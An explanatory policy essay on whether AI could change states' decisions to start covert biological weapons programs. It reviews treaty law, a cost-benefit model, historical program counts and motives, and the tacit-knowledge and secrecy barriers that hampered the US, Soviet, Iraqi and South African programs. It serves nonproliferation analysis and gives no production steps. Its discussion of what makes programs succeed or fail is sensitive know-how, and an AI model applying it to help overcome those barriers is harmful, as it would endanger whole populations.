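# How AI could change states' decisions to start covert biological weapons programs

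## What is a covert biological weapons program, and what would a government weigh before starting one?

A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism or a toxin, together with a means of delivering it, that its makers intend for hostile use against people, animals or plants. Toxins are poisons that living things produce, though chemists can also synthesise some of them. Unlike a virus or a bacterium, a toxin cannot multiply in its victim or spread from one person to the next. *Biological Weapons*, an overview from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists uses beyond the battlefield, including political assassination and the infection of crops or livestock to cause food shortages and economic loss.

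A state biological weapons program is an organised government effort to develop or produce biological weapons, whether run by the military or a security service. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), count about two dozen countries that have had one since the beginning of the twentieth century. Most of these programs had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed an effective weapon. Governments hid nearly all of them, and only the United States and Egypt admitted to a biological weapons capability while their programs were active. A program started today would almost certainly be covert too. Governments now also have a legal reason for secrecy, because 189 states, by the count in UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, belong to the treaty that bans these weapons outright.

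### What the law forbids

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 was a response to gas warfare in the First World War. Its drafters considered only poison gas until Poland suggested adding bacteriological methods (Tuzmukhamedov 2021). The Protocol bans only the use of these weapons in war, so a government could join it and still research, produce and store them.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, closed that gap. Its members undertake "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. They must also destroy any they have and may not help anyone else get them. Tuzmukhamedov reads "never in any circumstances" to mean that a member may not keep biological weapons even to retaliate in kind if an enemy uses them first. The treaty also refers to "hostile purposes" alongside armed conflict,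 which on the same reading extends the ban to violence short of war, including internal disturbances. The ban therefore covers a toxin that a security service keeps for use against dissidents.

Article I of the BWC covers agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for prophylactic (disease-preventing), protective or other peaceful purposes, rather than listing forbidden organisms. This rule, which also appears in *Biological Agents*, a reference page of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), is usually called the general purpose criterion. It allows a laboratory to keep a small culture of anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine. The laboratory would break the rule if it kept more than vaccine work could explain, or if it intended any amount for a weapon.

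Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025), in *The INTENT Framework*, argue that this wording has kept the 1972 treaty usable. A pathogen designed with AI is still a biological agent, so a hostile purpose makes it illegal without any amendment to the treaty. The drawback is that purpose is hard to prove, and states can disagree about what counts as a biological weapon. In 1996 Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest, the insect *Thrips palmi*, from an aircraft. At the BWC meetings that followed, Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the treaty does not cover insects.

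The criterion is hardest to apply to defensive research. The BWC does not ban work on vaccines, antidotes or protective gear, and some of that work requires the same agents an attacker would use. A tutorial by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, describes cases that an outsider could interpret as either peaceful or offensive. An army that vaccinates its soldiers against anthrax might fear an enemy's attack, or it might want protection from a weapon of its own. Military doctors who try to obtain a deadly virus from abroad might be supplying a weapons program or contributing to a public health project. The equipment and techniques are often identical, and the difference is what the government intends to do with the results.

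No inspection body exists to settle such cases, because negotiations on a system of checks collapsed in 2001. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, which may then investigate.

### Capability and intent

This ambiguity is called dual use, meaning that the same knowledge, equipment or research can serve both peaceful and hostile ends. Many technologies are dual use, but biology is an unusually difficult case for arms control. In *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, an essay collection from NTI (2024), Tristan Volpe observes that outsiders can hardly tell military biotechnology from civilian, and that the military and civilian economies share much of it. Volpe calls this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. Checking compliance would have to be intrusive and expensive, and Cross and Carus add that it might still miss a violation.

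The ambiguity probably varies across the stages of a program, which are broadly research, acquisition, production, weaponisation and delivery. Early research can look exactly like ordinary biomedical science, but a filled munition has few innocent explanations. Nathan Paxton, who edited the NTI collection, suggests that a state's purpose may become easier to discern as its program moves through these stages.

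To move from one phase to the next, a team needs tacit knowledge as well as written instructions. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people gain by doing the work alongside others who already know how. In another of the NTI essays, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives the example of a biologist who says that cells "look happy", which probably means that they are ready for the experiment. The signs differ between experiments, and only someone with long practice can recognize them. She argues that a lack of this kind of skill, much more than a lack of access to materials or technology, is the barrier to a working weapon.

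A state has the capability to make a biological weapon if it has the equipment, materials and skill. Cross and Carus define intent as the political will to establish and support a biological weapons capability, and to use such weapons. Capability is weak evidence of intent, because any country with good universities and a large pharmaceutical industry already has much of the capability, and very few such countries have a program. But Cross and Carus allow that even potential capabilities can shape intent. A laboratory that could make a weapon gives somebody in government a reason to ask whether it should.

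A government may also be able to hedge, which means building civilian capacity that would be useful for weapons later while putting off the decision to make any. Paxton takes this idea from Vipin Narang's work on nuclear weapons and finds no evidence that a state has deliberately done it with biology. But a hedge that consisted only of civilian research would be nearly invisible from outside, so the lack of evidence is only a weak reason to think no state has done it.

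Two kinds of AI tool are relevant to such a program. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can explain, plan and troubleshoot, among other tasks. Biological AI tools are specialised systems that learn from biological data, for example to predict or design proteins. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a count of 1,107 of these specialised tools in 76 countries. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises an expert roundtable whose participants thought that general-purpose models can lower the barrier for a wider range of users, and that specialised tools may extend what sophisticated teams can do. The distinction is blurring, since leading language models can now find and operate protein design tools, according to *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026),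 a benchmark of that skill.

Much of the public discussion of AI and biological weapons concerns a lone attacker. A commentary in TIME argues that this focus leaves threats from states "dangerously under-examined". GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models individuals or very small groups who try to cause an epidemic, and warns that misuse by states requires separate analysis. States differ because a government can hire the experts that a lone attacker lacks, so AI's help with expertise may matter less to it. A government also has far more to lose from discovery.

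### The calculation

In the opening essay of the NTI collection, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane argue that denying materials and know-how to a well-resourced state is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. Prevention, in their view, has to work on the government's own reckoning of costs and benefits. A simple inequality captures that reckoning. A government gains by starting a program if

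*pB* − *C* − *qL* > *A*

Here *p* is the chance that the program yields a useful weapon and *B* is what that weapon would be worth, so *pB* is the expected benefit. *C* is the cost, which the government pays whether or not the program succeeds. *q* is the chance that the program is exposed, and *L* is the loss if it is. *A* is the value of the best alternative, which may be a different weapon or no new weapon.

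A program's purpose determines what counts as useful, and so the size of *p*. A security service that wants to kill one exile quietly needs far less than an army that wants to affect a battle. The same laboratory could have a fair chance of meeting the service's needs and almost no chance of meeting the army's. Cross and Carus know of only two states, the Soviet Union and the United States, that developed the ability to spread biological agents on a large scale.

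The experts disagree most about *B*. Yassif, Korol and Kane list several things a government might want: a deniable attack on a rival's economy, a strike that spared its own population and its allies, or a deterrent cheaper than nuclear arms. Cross and Carus reject deterrence as a benefit, because an enemy must know about a weapon to fear it, and a BWC member cannot announce a biological arsenal without admitting a violation. The need for secrecy also rules out prestige. The remaining uses are small covert operations, such as assassination, sabotage or attacks on farming, whose only appeal is deniability. For an agent that could start a pandemic, *B* may well be negative, because the disease could spread to the state's own population. Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue in the NTI collection that such pathogens are too uncontrollable to be useful for attack or deterrence.

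*C* includes money, years of work by scientists whom the government could have employed elsewhere, and the inefficiency of secrecy, which stops colleagues from talking to one another. It also includes the risk of an accident. An accidental release would harm the state's own people and might reveal the program, which links *C* to *q*.

As for *q*, Cross and Carus think that intelligence services are largely incapable of detecting a small covert program, because its research looks like civilian science. Large military programs have more visible signs, such as dedicated units and training exercises. *L* can range from diplomatic isolation and sanctions to military action. It is uncertain how much of this a violator would suffer, because no defined international mechanism exists for holding one to account, as Yassif and colleagues point out. The nearest precedents involve chemical weapons. For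 example, at least 27 countries expelled Russian diplomats after the 2018 nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury, England. *L* is presumably smaller for a government already under heavy sanctions.

*A* represents the government's alternatives, which discussions of technology tend to leave out. A biological program has to be a better option than anything else the government could use for the same problem, such as conventional forces, a cyberattack or, for a few states, nuclear weapons. Cross and Carus include this opportunity cost among the things a government must weigh, along with domestic politics, the security environment and the political consequences of breaking a norm.

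Rearranging the inequality, for any positive *B*, gives the lowest chance of success at which a program is worth starting:

*p* > (*A* + *C* + *qL*) / *B*

If the top of the fraction is larger than *B*, no improvement in the chance of success will be enough, because *p* cannot exceed 1. Cross and Carus make essentially this argument, without the algebra, against what they call technological determinism, the belief that states adopt a weapon because technology has put it within reach. Making a weapon easier to build changes little if the weapon has little value. However, this argument depends on the low estimate of *B* being right, and better technology may change more than *p*. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center warns that AI-enabled biotechnology can reduce the expertise, time, cost and number of iterations that a biological weapon requires, which would also lower *C*. A tool that made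 a weapon more precise or harder to trace would change *B* or *q*.

Changing one term can also change the others. Hiring more scientists may raise *p*, but it also raises *C* and means more people could reveal the program. Officials also have to estimate every term, and they may be wrong. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley worries that constant talk of how easy these weapons are to make will attract governments and terrorist groups by inflating their estimate of *p*, and proposes publicising how often past programs failed, which would affect estimates of *p* and *C*. Yassif and colleagues focus on transparency, tracing the source of attacks and punishing violators, which affect *q* and *L*.

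Moral revulsion is hard to fit into this calculation. It could be counted in *L* as part of the disgrace that follows exposure, but Michelle Bentley, also writing for NTI, describes a stronger taboo, rooted in disgust at disease, that keeps leaders from wanting the weapon in the first place. Leaders who hold that taboo would never make the calculation. Cross and Carus reply that poor military usefulness better explains why programs are scarce, and that states readily agree to give up weapons they think useless. The historical record doesn't clearly favor either explanation, because a weapon that is both repulsive and unreliable would go unused under both.

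Decisions to start programs have often been less deliberate than the inequality implies, so it is more useful for sorting evidence than for predicting what a cabinet will do. Cross and Carus find no carefully considered strategic rationale for some programs. Influential scientists pressed for several of them with only vague notions of how the weapons would be used, and the military purpose came later, if at all. Mussolini eventually supported Italy's program, but it is unclear whether he knew about it when it began. In Germany, the SS pursued offensive work against Hitler's explicit orders. In such cases, a laboratory director or security chief who starts a program may count the budget and influence as *B*, while the state would bear most of *L* if the program were discovered.

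## Which states have had programs, and why did they start them?

W. Seth Carus surveyed the public evidence on 44 countries suspected of pursuing biological weapons between 1915 and 2015. Nathan Paxton and Jaime Yassif, in their introduction to the NTI essay collection, call his survey the most comprehensive unclassified study of the subject. Carus concluded that 23 of the countries had a program or probably had one, that three only considered starting one, and that 18, about two in five, probably never had one.

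The evidence is stronger for some of the 23 than for others. Poor Toulabi (2021) points out in *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* that Carus sorted countries by whether their programs were known, probable, possible or doubtful. Counting only the known cases gives a shorter list.

### How researchers count programs

Poor Toulabi's doctoral dissertation contains a separate count of states that pursued or possessed biological weapons from 1946 to 2010. Under its rules, a state pursues biological weapons once its leaders decide to start a program to produce them, and possesses them once its leaders decide to produce and stockpile them. If no record of a decision survives, or if officials went ahead against their leaders' wishes, evidence of the work itself is enough. If toxins were the only biological agents a state worked on, and it also had a chemical weapons program, the toxin work counts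 as chemical. This rule can change the total because, according to Cross and Carus, assassinations with biological agents have invariably involved toxins.

Deciding which allegations to believe is harder than setting the rules. When Poor Toulabi traced published allegations to their origins, many turned out to rest on the same few sources, often government statements. Some had been repeated until readers took them for established fact. For example, British and American experts who inspected Libya after 2003 found that it had no biological program, though Western governments had long suspected one. Taiwan's case is still unresolved. According to Cross and Carus, many reports say Taiwan had or may have had a program in the 1970s and 1980s, but none gives any details, even though much is known about its equally secret nuclear program.

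Stricter treatment of such claims shortens the list of states considerably. A 2014 study by the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang listed 16 states that pursued biological weapons and 11 that possessed them between 1945 and 2000. Poor Toulabi lists ten pursuers and six possessors, which overlap and come to 11 different states, and leaves China undecided for lack of information. Nine of Horowitz and Narang's 16 pursuers are not on Poor Toulabi's list: Algeria, Bulgaria, Cuba, Iran, Laos, Libya, Syria, Taiwan and Vietnam.

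Researchers also disagree about recent programs. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy group, names seven countries still under suspicion: Egypt, Iran, Israel, Syria, North Korea, China and Russia. Poor Toulabi finds no program in Iran or Syria up to 2010, but counts Egypt's and Israel's programs as continuing past that date. Cross and Carus know of no reliable reports that Egypt or Israel continued such work into this century. According to the US government's 2025 compliance report, which they summarise, Russia and North Korea have offensive programs, Iran intends to pursue such work, and China's activities raise concern. Russia and North Korea are the only states that all these accounts identify as having, or being suspected of having, a program.

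Any count of current programs may also be too low. In a 2018 presentation published by UNODA, Carus noted that most programs were so small that many became known only after they had ended.

The number of programs running at once has always been small. Seven states had one between the two world wars, and Cross and Carus put the peak at ten, in the late 1970s. Poor Toulabi's dates give only six for 1977, or seven if China had one. The estimates still differ widely more than four decades later, but both are higher than the two to four programs that the US government now reports or worries about.

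The programs varied widely in size. Most were very small, but the Soviet program employed about 65,000 people at its height and lasted for more than six decades. The American program had around 3,400 staff during the Cold War. Iraq's had about 100 in the 1980s, only a quarter of whom worked on research, production, testing or weapons. South Africa's two main chemical and biological laboratories had around 160 technical employees, few of whom knew that the work had an offensive side.

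### Why governments started them

Nobody outside the governments involved knows exactly why most biological weapons programs began. Leaders made the decisions in secret and hid the budgets, and most states still restrict access to the records of programs that ended long ago. Paxton, in the NTI collection, writes that specialists lack a grounded understanding of why states do or don't pursue these weapons. The cases historians know best come largely from countries that later opened their archives or whose governments fell, so they may not be typical.

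Historians can know that a state had a program without knowing why it started one. Poland's government began a biological weapons program in the 1930s, and Cross and Carus cannot say whether it wanted to match a suspected Soviet program or to give Poles a covert weapon against an occupying army. Only the first motive would have been a reaction to a rival's biological weapons.

The clearest example of states acting out of fear of a rival's program comes from the Second World War, when the Allies set up programs so they could retaliate if Germany used biological weapons first. They overestimated Germany's capabilities, and Western authorities seem to have had no idea of the extent of Japan's program, although Japan carried out the only large-scale biological attacks of the war, against China.

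Cross and Carus argue that US officials accepted poorly sourced reports about Germany as a justification for pursuing biological weapons, but that the reports did not drive the decision. Leading scientific advisers already saw these weapons as a possible new form of warfare. They included George Merck, who ran the drug company of the same name, and the bacteriologist Ira Baldwin.

Other countries had similar advocates. Frederick Banting, a co-discoverer of insulin, pressed for biological weapons work in Canada, and the bacteriologist Paul Fildes did so in Britain. The leading advocates elsewhere were Ishii Shiro, an army doctor, in Japan; Wouter Basson, also a military doctor, in South Africa; and Robert Symington in Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe). Such people often worked through networks of advisory committees, and Cross and Carus consider their influence decisive in creating some programs.

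An advocate still needs a government willing to fund a program. Banting and Fildes could point to the war with Germany, and Basson and Symington served governments fighting insurgencies. Advocacy is probably a better explanation for why a frightened government chose biological weapons over other weapons than for why it was frightened.

The governments of Rhodesia and South Africa feared their domestic opponents more than foreign biological weapons. Both represented white minorities and faced armed African nationalist movements. They wanted weapons for assassination, sabotage and counterinsurgency, which required only small quantities and a good chance of escaping blame. Rhodesia's political leaders were complicit in the program but worked hard to distance themselves from it. South Africa was militarily stronger than its neighbours in the 1980s and had nuclear weapons, so it had little need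 for biological weapons to deter an invasion.

These two programs were less unusual than they may seem. Cross and Carus find that most programs since the Second World War have been run by intelligence and security services and focused on assassination. Targets have included opposition politicians, dissidents, journalists, defectors, and leaders of religious groups and trade unions. These limited aims help explain why so many programs stayed small.

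Expected military value appears to have mattered most in the two largest programs. NTI's *United States Biological Overview* describes an extensive American effort that included weapons against people and crops. By the late 1950s, the Americans were concentrating on attacks over large areas. Poor Toulabi judges that no other program had both the aim of causing casualties on the scale of nuclear weapons and the means to do it.

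The military reasoning behind the few large military programs is less clear than their size would suggest. So little information survives about how Soviet commanders meant to use biological weapons that Cross and Carus question whether the Soviet military had a battlefield doctrine for them at all. They attribute the large programs primarily to internal politics, bureaucracy and perceptions of threat. Across all programs, they think perceived usefulness has probably mattered more than any other motive, but they count assassination and sabotage as uses.

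Poor Toulabi compared the circumstances in which states began to pursue these weapons more systematically, using qualitative comparative analysis. This method searches a small set of cases for combinations of conditions that consistently accompany an outcome. The study covered seven cases after 1946 in which a state began to pursue the weapons. In five, the state had a long-standing rival with biological weapons and little unrest at home: France in 1948, Egypt in 1958, North Korea in 1964, and Iraq in 1974 and again in 1985. The other two, Rhodesia in 1976 and South Africa in 1981, had no such rival but a great deal of unrest at home.

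The pattern matches what historians know about Rhodesia and South Africa, but it is based on only seven cases. Poor Toulabi looked for the best-fitting set of four conditions from a list of eight. There are 70 possible sets, and one could easily fit seven cases by chance. The existence of an armed rival also doesn't prove that a government knew or cared about the rival's weapons.

The comparison does help explain an odd result elsewhere in the dissertation. In a statistical model of the same data, domestic unrest *lowers* the risk that a state will start a biological program, probably because most of the states that started one had little unrest at the time. An average across all countries doesn't show that unrest seems to have been the main reason for starting a program in two of them.

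### Are biological weapons a "poor man's atomic bomb"?

One popular theory is that states turn to chemical and biological weapons because they cannot afford or build nuclear ones. The idea is nearly as old as the atomic bomb. In November 1945 Merck told the US Secretary of War that many countries, large and small, could develop biological agents without vast expense or huge production facilities. By the late 1980s American officials were regularly warning that the "poor man's atomic bomb" was spreading through the developing world.

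Horowitz and Narang tested the theory statistically. If biological weapons are a substitute for nuclear ones, a state that is still seeking nuclear weapons should be more likely than others to start a biological program, and a state that already has them should be less likely. They estimated how each condition changes the risk that a state will start a program in a given year, expressed as a hazard ratio, where 2 means the risk doubles, 0.5 means it halves, and 1 means no difference. They found roughly what the theory predicts and called the results "remarkably consistent with the popular notion".

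Poor Toulabi then ran the same model with the new list of programs. The table gives the hazard ratios for starting a biological program. The controls include income, alliances, treaty membership and unrest. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5 percent level.

| The state's nuclear status | Horowitz and Narang, basic model | Horowitz and Narang, with controls | Poor Toulabi, basic model | Poor Toulabi, with controls |
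|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has nuclear weapons | almost 0* | almost 0* | 0.84 | 1.99 |
| Is seeking nuclear weapons | 2.26* | 1.99 | 2.60* | 1.65 |

In the first row, the original study found that having nuclear weapons all but eliminated the risk of starting a biological program, while the new one finds no significant effect. Poor Toulabi traces the original result to a flaw in the test. Most nuclear states in Horowitz and Narang's data already had biological weapons when they acquired nuclear ones, so they could not start a biological program afterwards. The near-zero estimate therefore rests on only a handful of other nuclear states, and it tells us very little about whether having nuclear weapons makes a government less interested in biological ones.

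The second row hardly changes. Poor Toulabi concludes that neither having nor seeking nuclear weapons has a significant effect, but for seeking them, this holds only after controls are added. In the basic model, states seeking nuclear weapons were about two and a half times as likely to start a biological program. They may have wanted a substitute, but it is equally possible that a government in serious danger, or one with great military ambitions, tries to get every powerful weapon it can. There are too few cases to settle the matter, since only five countries in Horowitz and Narang's data ever pursued both weapons at the same time.

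Income per person made no substantive difference in either study, although a weapon for the poor should appeal most to poor states. But in the new model, states with a nuclear-armed ally had less than half the risk of starting a biological program than other states did. Poor Toulabi does not treat this as support for the theory, but it is roughly what one would expect if some governments wanted biological weapons for protection and lost interest when an ally provided it.

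The theory that states seek biological weapons as a substitute for nuclear ones fits the history less well than it fits the statistics. The United States, the Soviet Union, France, South Africa and Israel all had biological programs alongside nuclear ones, according to Poor Toulabi, and many states began work on biological weapons before nuclear weapons existed. Britain, France and the United States did later drop their biological programs and rely on nuclear weapons for deterrence, which suggests that a nuclear arsenal can make a biological one seem unnecessary. But that doesn't mean states without nuclear weapons will seek biological ones, and most never have.

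Iraq comes closest to fitting the theory that states seek biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb". Its officials said they had intended their biological weapons as a deterrent and a "stopgap measure", because a nuclear weapon would take so long to develop. They gave this explanation afterwards, and governments have reasons to present such work as defensive. Otherwise, the argument has come almost entirely from people outside the states it describes. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute remarked in the early 1970s that no "poor man" had ever been heard to make it. Poor Toulabi has since found one leader who did, the Iranian parliamentary speaker Hashemi Rafsanjani, in 1988. By then Iraq had been attacking Iran with chemical weapons for years, and Poor Toulabi reads Rafsanjani's remark as a call for the means to respond in kind.

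### Did states alarm one another into starting programs?

Another general explanation is the security dilemma, an idea from the study of arms races. A state arms itself for protection, its rivals cannot tell that its purpose is defensive, and they arm in response. All of them end up less safe, even if each wanted only to protect itself. Biology seems prone to this problem because much of it is dual use, meaning that the same work can serve peaceful or hostile purposes.

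Cross and Carus find little evidence that arms racing accounts for past biological weapons programs. The classic arms races involved battleships, bombers and missiles, which rivals could see and count. States hide their biological programs and seldom keep stockpiles, so a government cannot tell whether it has caught up with a rival, and a program that stays secret does not alarm other states. Even where a government did seem to be reacting to an enemy, Cross and Carus doubt that wanting a matching weapon was its main reason.

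States can also act on suspicion rather than knowledge, however. In the Second World War, the Allies built programs because they feared a German one, which was much weaker than they thought. This is the closest case on record to a security dilemma, but as far as published accounts show, the Allies did not mistake defensive work, such as a German vaccine laboratory, for offensive work. They believed that Germany was preparing to attack with biological weapons.

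In five cases, Poor Toulabi found that the state starting a program had a biologically armed rival. These cases raise a similar difficulty. Egypt began its program in 1958, ten years after the date Poor Toulabi gives for Israel's. If Egyptian leaders knew or guessed what Israel had, they may have wanted the means to retaliate. They would then have been responding to an actual weapon, and better information about Israel's laboratories would have given them more reason to start a program, rather than reassuring them as it would in a true security dilemma.

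For about a decade, Russia's government has falsely accused the United States and other countries of running biological weapons programs. These accusations offer a weak test of the theory that suspicion alone can set off an arms race. Cross and Carus see no evidence that any state has responded by starting its own program. But few governments other than Russia's allies seem to have believed the accusations, and a state that did respond would have kept its program secret.

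## What held past programs back?

Most states that started a biological weapons program ended up with little that their armed forces could use. The best-developed explanation comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation at George Mason University. In her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she compares the programs of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and argues that skill is a greater barrier than materials. Governments struggled to build and keep a group of people who could do the work, and secrecy made this harder.

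Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks analysts tend to miss this because they borrow their methods from the study of nuclear weapons. A nuclear program needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are expensive and hard to produce, so analysts track the material and the machines that make it. Suppliers sell most biological equipment openly for civilian work, so the same method makes biological weapons look easy to make. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a podcast interview, she recalls asking a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make a biological weapon. He said it would be easy. She then asked him to talk through every stage, and at each one he thought of something else the group would have to know or another specialist it would need. By the end he had decided it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists changed their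 minds in the same way.

### Skill that people and teams hold

Tacit knowledge is slow to pass on, even when nobody is hiding anything. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Belgian researcher who spent about a year at a New York laboratory learning a routine task that universities commonly teach. The researcher mastered it there but could not repeat it in Belgium, perhaps because of some local difference that nobody had measured.

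Her other example comes from physics. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported values for the quality of sapphire that were so high that Western colleagues suspected them of making the numbers up. After the Soviet Union broke up, one of the Soviet scientists visited a British laboratory and showed that they had used oil from human skin to grease the thread that held the sapphire, where Western scientists used animal grease. Even then, the British team needed about a year to match the Soviet results. She thinks they persisted because they had seen that the results were possible.

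Large projects also depend on what she calls communal knowledge, which a team holds collectively and no member has in full. In the 1990s, the United States and other governments paid former Soviet weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they would not take their skills abroad. She thought this sensible at first, but later concluded that, at institutes where the important knowledge was communal, the payments were keeping together teams that could restart a program.

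Without practice, such knowledge fades. In a roundtable on the book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), Alex Spelling gives an example from the American nuclear complex. Specialists retired after the Cold War, and when the government tried to make a foam for Trident missile warheads again in the early 2000s, it ran into technical problems and rising costs.

Weapons scientists took years to learn their work. Vector, a Soviet institute founded in the 1970s, recruited leading virologists and had weapons scientists from another institute to train them, but its staff still needed about five years. American scientists told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that about two decades of their 27-year program passed before they felt they knew enough about their agents to use them as weapons. These are recollections from long afterwards, and "enough" is vague, but her theory would predict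 the difference between the two programs, since the Americans began with nobody to teach them.

Kathleen Vogel, a close collaborator of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, studied a former Soviet bioweapons plant at Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan. Moscow chose the site to replace a plant at Sverdlovsk, where an anthrax leak in 1979 had killed dozens of people and stopped production, according to Caspian Post's *Kazakhstans Stepnogorsk*. The Soviet government had the documents and could pay for the equipment, but Vogel's *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* found that a militarily useful weapon was "not merely reducible to money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure". It also required skills that existed only in the experience of the people who had done the work.

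The Stepnogorsk plant did eventually work. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, reports that later visits to Soviet production sites, including Stepnogorsk, revealed "astonishing production capacities". Moscow had experienced people available because the military and civilian branches of its program shared some staff and technology, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan*. A government starting from nothing would not have such people.

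### How skill spreads, or fails to

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley sorts the conditions that help or hinder learning into internal and external factors. The internal ones are how a program organises its work, how its managers behave, and the social setting, including whether colleagues trust one another and share a technical vocabulary. These matter because a weapon passes through several specialist teams, from microbiologists to engineers, and goes back and forth between them when problems arise. People who work close together, or who move between teams, pass on knowledge that nobody thinks to write down. Where managers punish failure, staff hide it or invent results, as they did in the Soviet and Iraqi programs.

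The external factors are political priority, economic circumstances, the program's location, and foreign help, including whether it comes when the recipient can absorb it. Libya, for example, bought centrifuges for enriching uranium, but according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley they stayed in their crates because nobody there knew how to use them. Political attention can also harm a program, because leaders who care about it may set impossible goals or replace its scientists with people they trust.

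A good manager can protect the scientists from some of this. In the Manhattan Project, General Leslie Groves kept political leaders informed and secured funding while Robert Oppenheimer ran the laboratory at Los Alamos. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls a manager like Groves a "heterogeneous engineer", a term she takes from the historian Thomas Hughes. The American biological program never had one, she says, and its projects stopped and started as support came and went.

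### What secrecy costs

A government that wants to hide a program divides the work, limits what each person knows, and hires for loyalty. Smithson describes how this worked in the Soviet Union after 1972. Most recruits accepted what looked like ordinary research jobs, then found that they were not allowed to talk to scientists in neighbouring laboratories. The best later received clearance to a second level, where officials told them the work was purely defensive. They learned that it was offensive only at the third level, and heard about specific weapons at the fourth. Few ever knew the full scope of even their own institute's work.

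Managers also had limited access to information. When an intelligence officer brought Ken Alibek the secret decree on converting the Stepnogorsk plant, Alibek could read only the sections on his own duties. He later became deputy director of Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that hid much of the Soviet program.

Under these rules, scientists often did not know that someone elsewhere in the program had already solved their problem. *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons*, Kavita Berger's 2015 review of the book for the Arms Control Association, notes that some former Soviet scientists described falsifying results to avoid punishment, and that others had followed orders they knew were unrealistic.

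Another review, *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development* (Nolan 2015), notes that the Soviet authorities let scientists communicate more freely in selected cases, and that success rates improved. This is some of the best evidence for the theory, because it compares the Soviet program with itself. But the authorities relaxed the rules when they badly wanted a particular innovation or more production, and those projects may also have received more money and attention.

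The secrecy rules also didn't fully stop information from spreading. Biopreparat scientists learned about high-level plans from military colleagues, who talked while they worked together or relaxed, according to NDU Press (2016). Tacit knowledge spreads through the same kind of contact, so the program's scientists may have learned more than its security officers intended.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley credits the BWC with imposing these burdens. She argues that hiding a program leads to bad organisation and bad science, so even a treaty without inspectors slows the program down. Most analysts regret that the treaty drove programs underground, and she agrees that they are harder to detect there. The measures a government takes to lower *q*, the chance of exposure, also lower *p*, the chance of getting a useful weapon, and raise *C*, the cost.

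### Four programs compared

The table gives the size, cost and results of the four state programs. The durations and costs come from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. Secret budgets are hard to reconstruct, so only large differences in cost are meaningful.

| Program | Staff | Duration and cost | What it produced | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 3,400 during the Cold War | 27 years, about $700 million | A small arsenal of bombs with about six agents | No missiles to deliver them, and weapons that did not meet military needs |
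| Soviet Union | About 65,000 at its height | More than 60 years, about $35 billion | Weapons based on several traditional agents, and a very large production capacity | Disputed results from two decades of work on engineered agents |
| Iraq | About 100 | About 20 years, with more than $80 million in the last five | Agents and filled bombs | Bombs that were ineffective |
| South Africa | About 160 technical staff at its two main laboratories | 12 years, more than $30 million | Poisons for assassination | No weapon for use on a larger scale |

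The American program did less well than its internal factors would suggest. Its scientists could talk to and learn from colleagues at universities, companies and allied laboratories, except in the early years, when Nolan says excessive classification caused problems like those in the Soviet program. But about a dozen agencies had a say in the program's decisions, the government reorganised it repeatedly, and officials disagreed about what the weapons were for.

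The Soviet program had about 19 times as many people and cost about 50 times as much. After 1972 it spread across the government. Smithson counts roughly 30,000 people working on weapons in Biopreparat, 15,000 under the Ministry of Defense and 10,000 under the Ministry of Agriculture. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes nearly 50 institutes and plants working under civilian cover, and five military ones. The KGB and the Communist Party had representatives in every facility. Some directors shielded their scientists and made real progress, but the program was so fragmented that their advances did not reach other institutes.

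Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that by the 1960s the Soviet program had achieved about as much as the American one, despite starting 20 years earlier, and that in its last two decades its work on genetically engineered agents produced no weapons. Earlier political damage probably explains the slow progress up to the 1960s, which came before the BWC and so cannot be due to it. Stalin's purges killed or imprisoned many researchers, and the state backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics and held back Soviet biology for decades.

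Smithson, who interviewed more than 100 former Soviet weapons scientists, disputes the second point. She reports that some engineered strains did become weapons, and that the economic collapse of 1991 halted work on the most novel ones before production. If so, that part of the program ended for lack of money, after poor learning had only delayed it. Her account relies partly on Alibek, whose production figures the CIA and the US Department of Defense considered exaggerated.

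Iraq's program became less competent over time. Smithson writes that in the 1970s it attracted top graduates with offers of advanced study and foreign travel. By the mid-1980s, loyalty to the ruling Ba'ath Party mattered more than grades or technical skill. Scientists looking for favour and funds pitched pet projects to officials who may not have understood them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that the scientists with real expertise often had it in the wrong field, including one who specialised in cancer.

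South Africa's program suffered from too little supervision. Political and military leaders left its director, Wouter Basson, almost entirely alone, and at one point a dentist loyal to him ran one of the facilities. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that Basson used his freedom for personal gain, though a South African court acquitted him of fraud and other charges in 2002.

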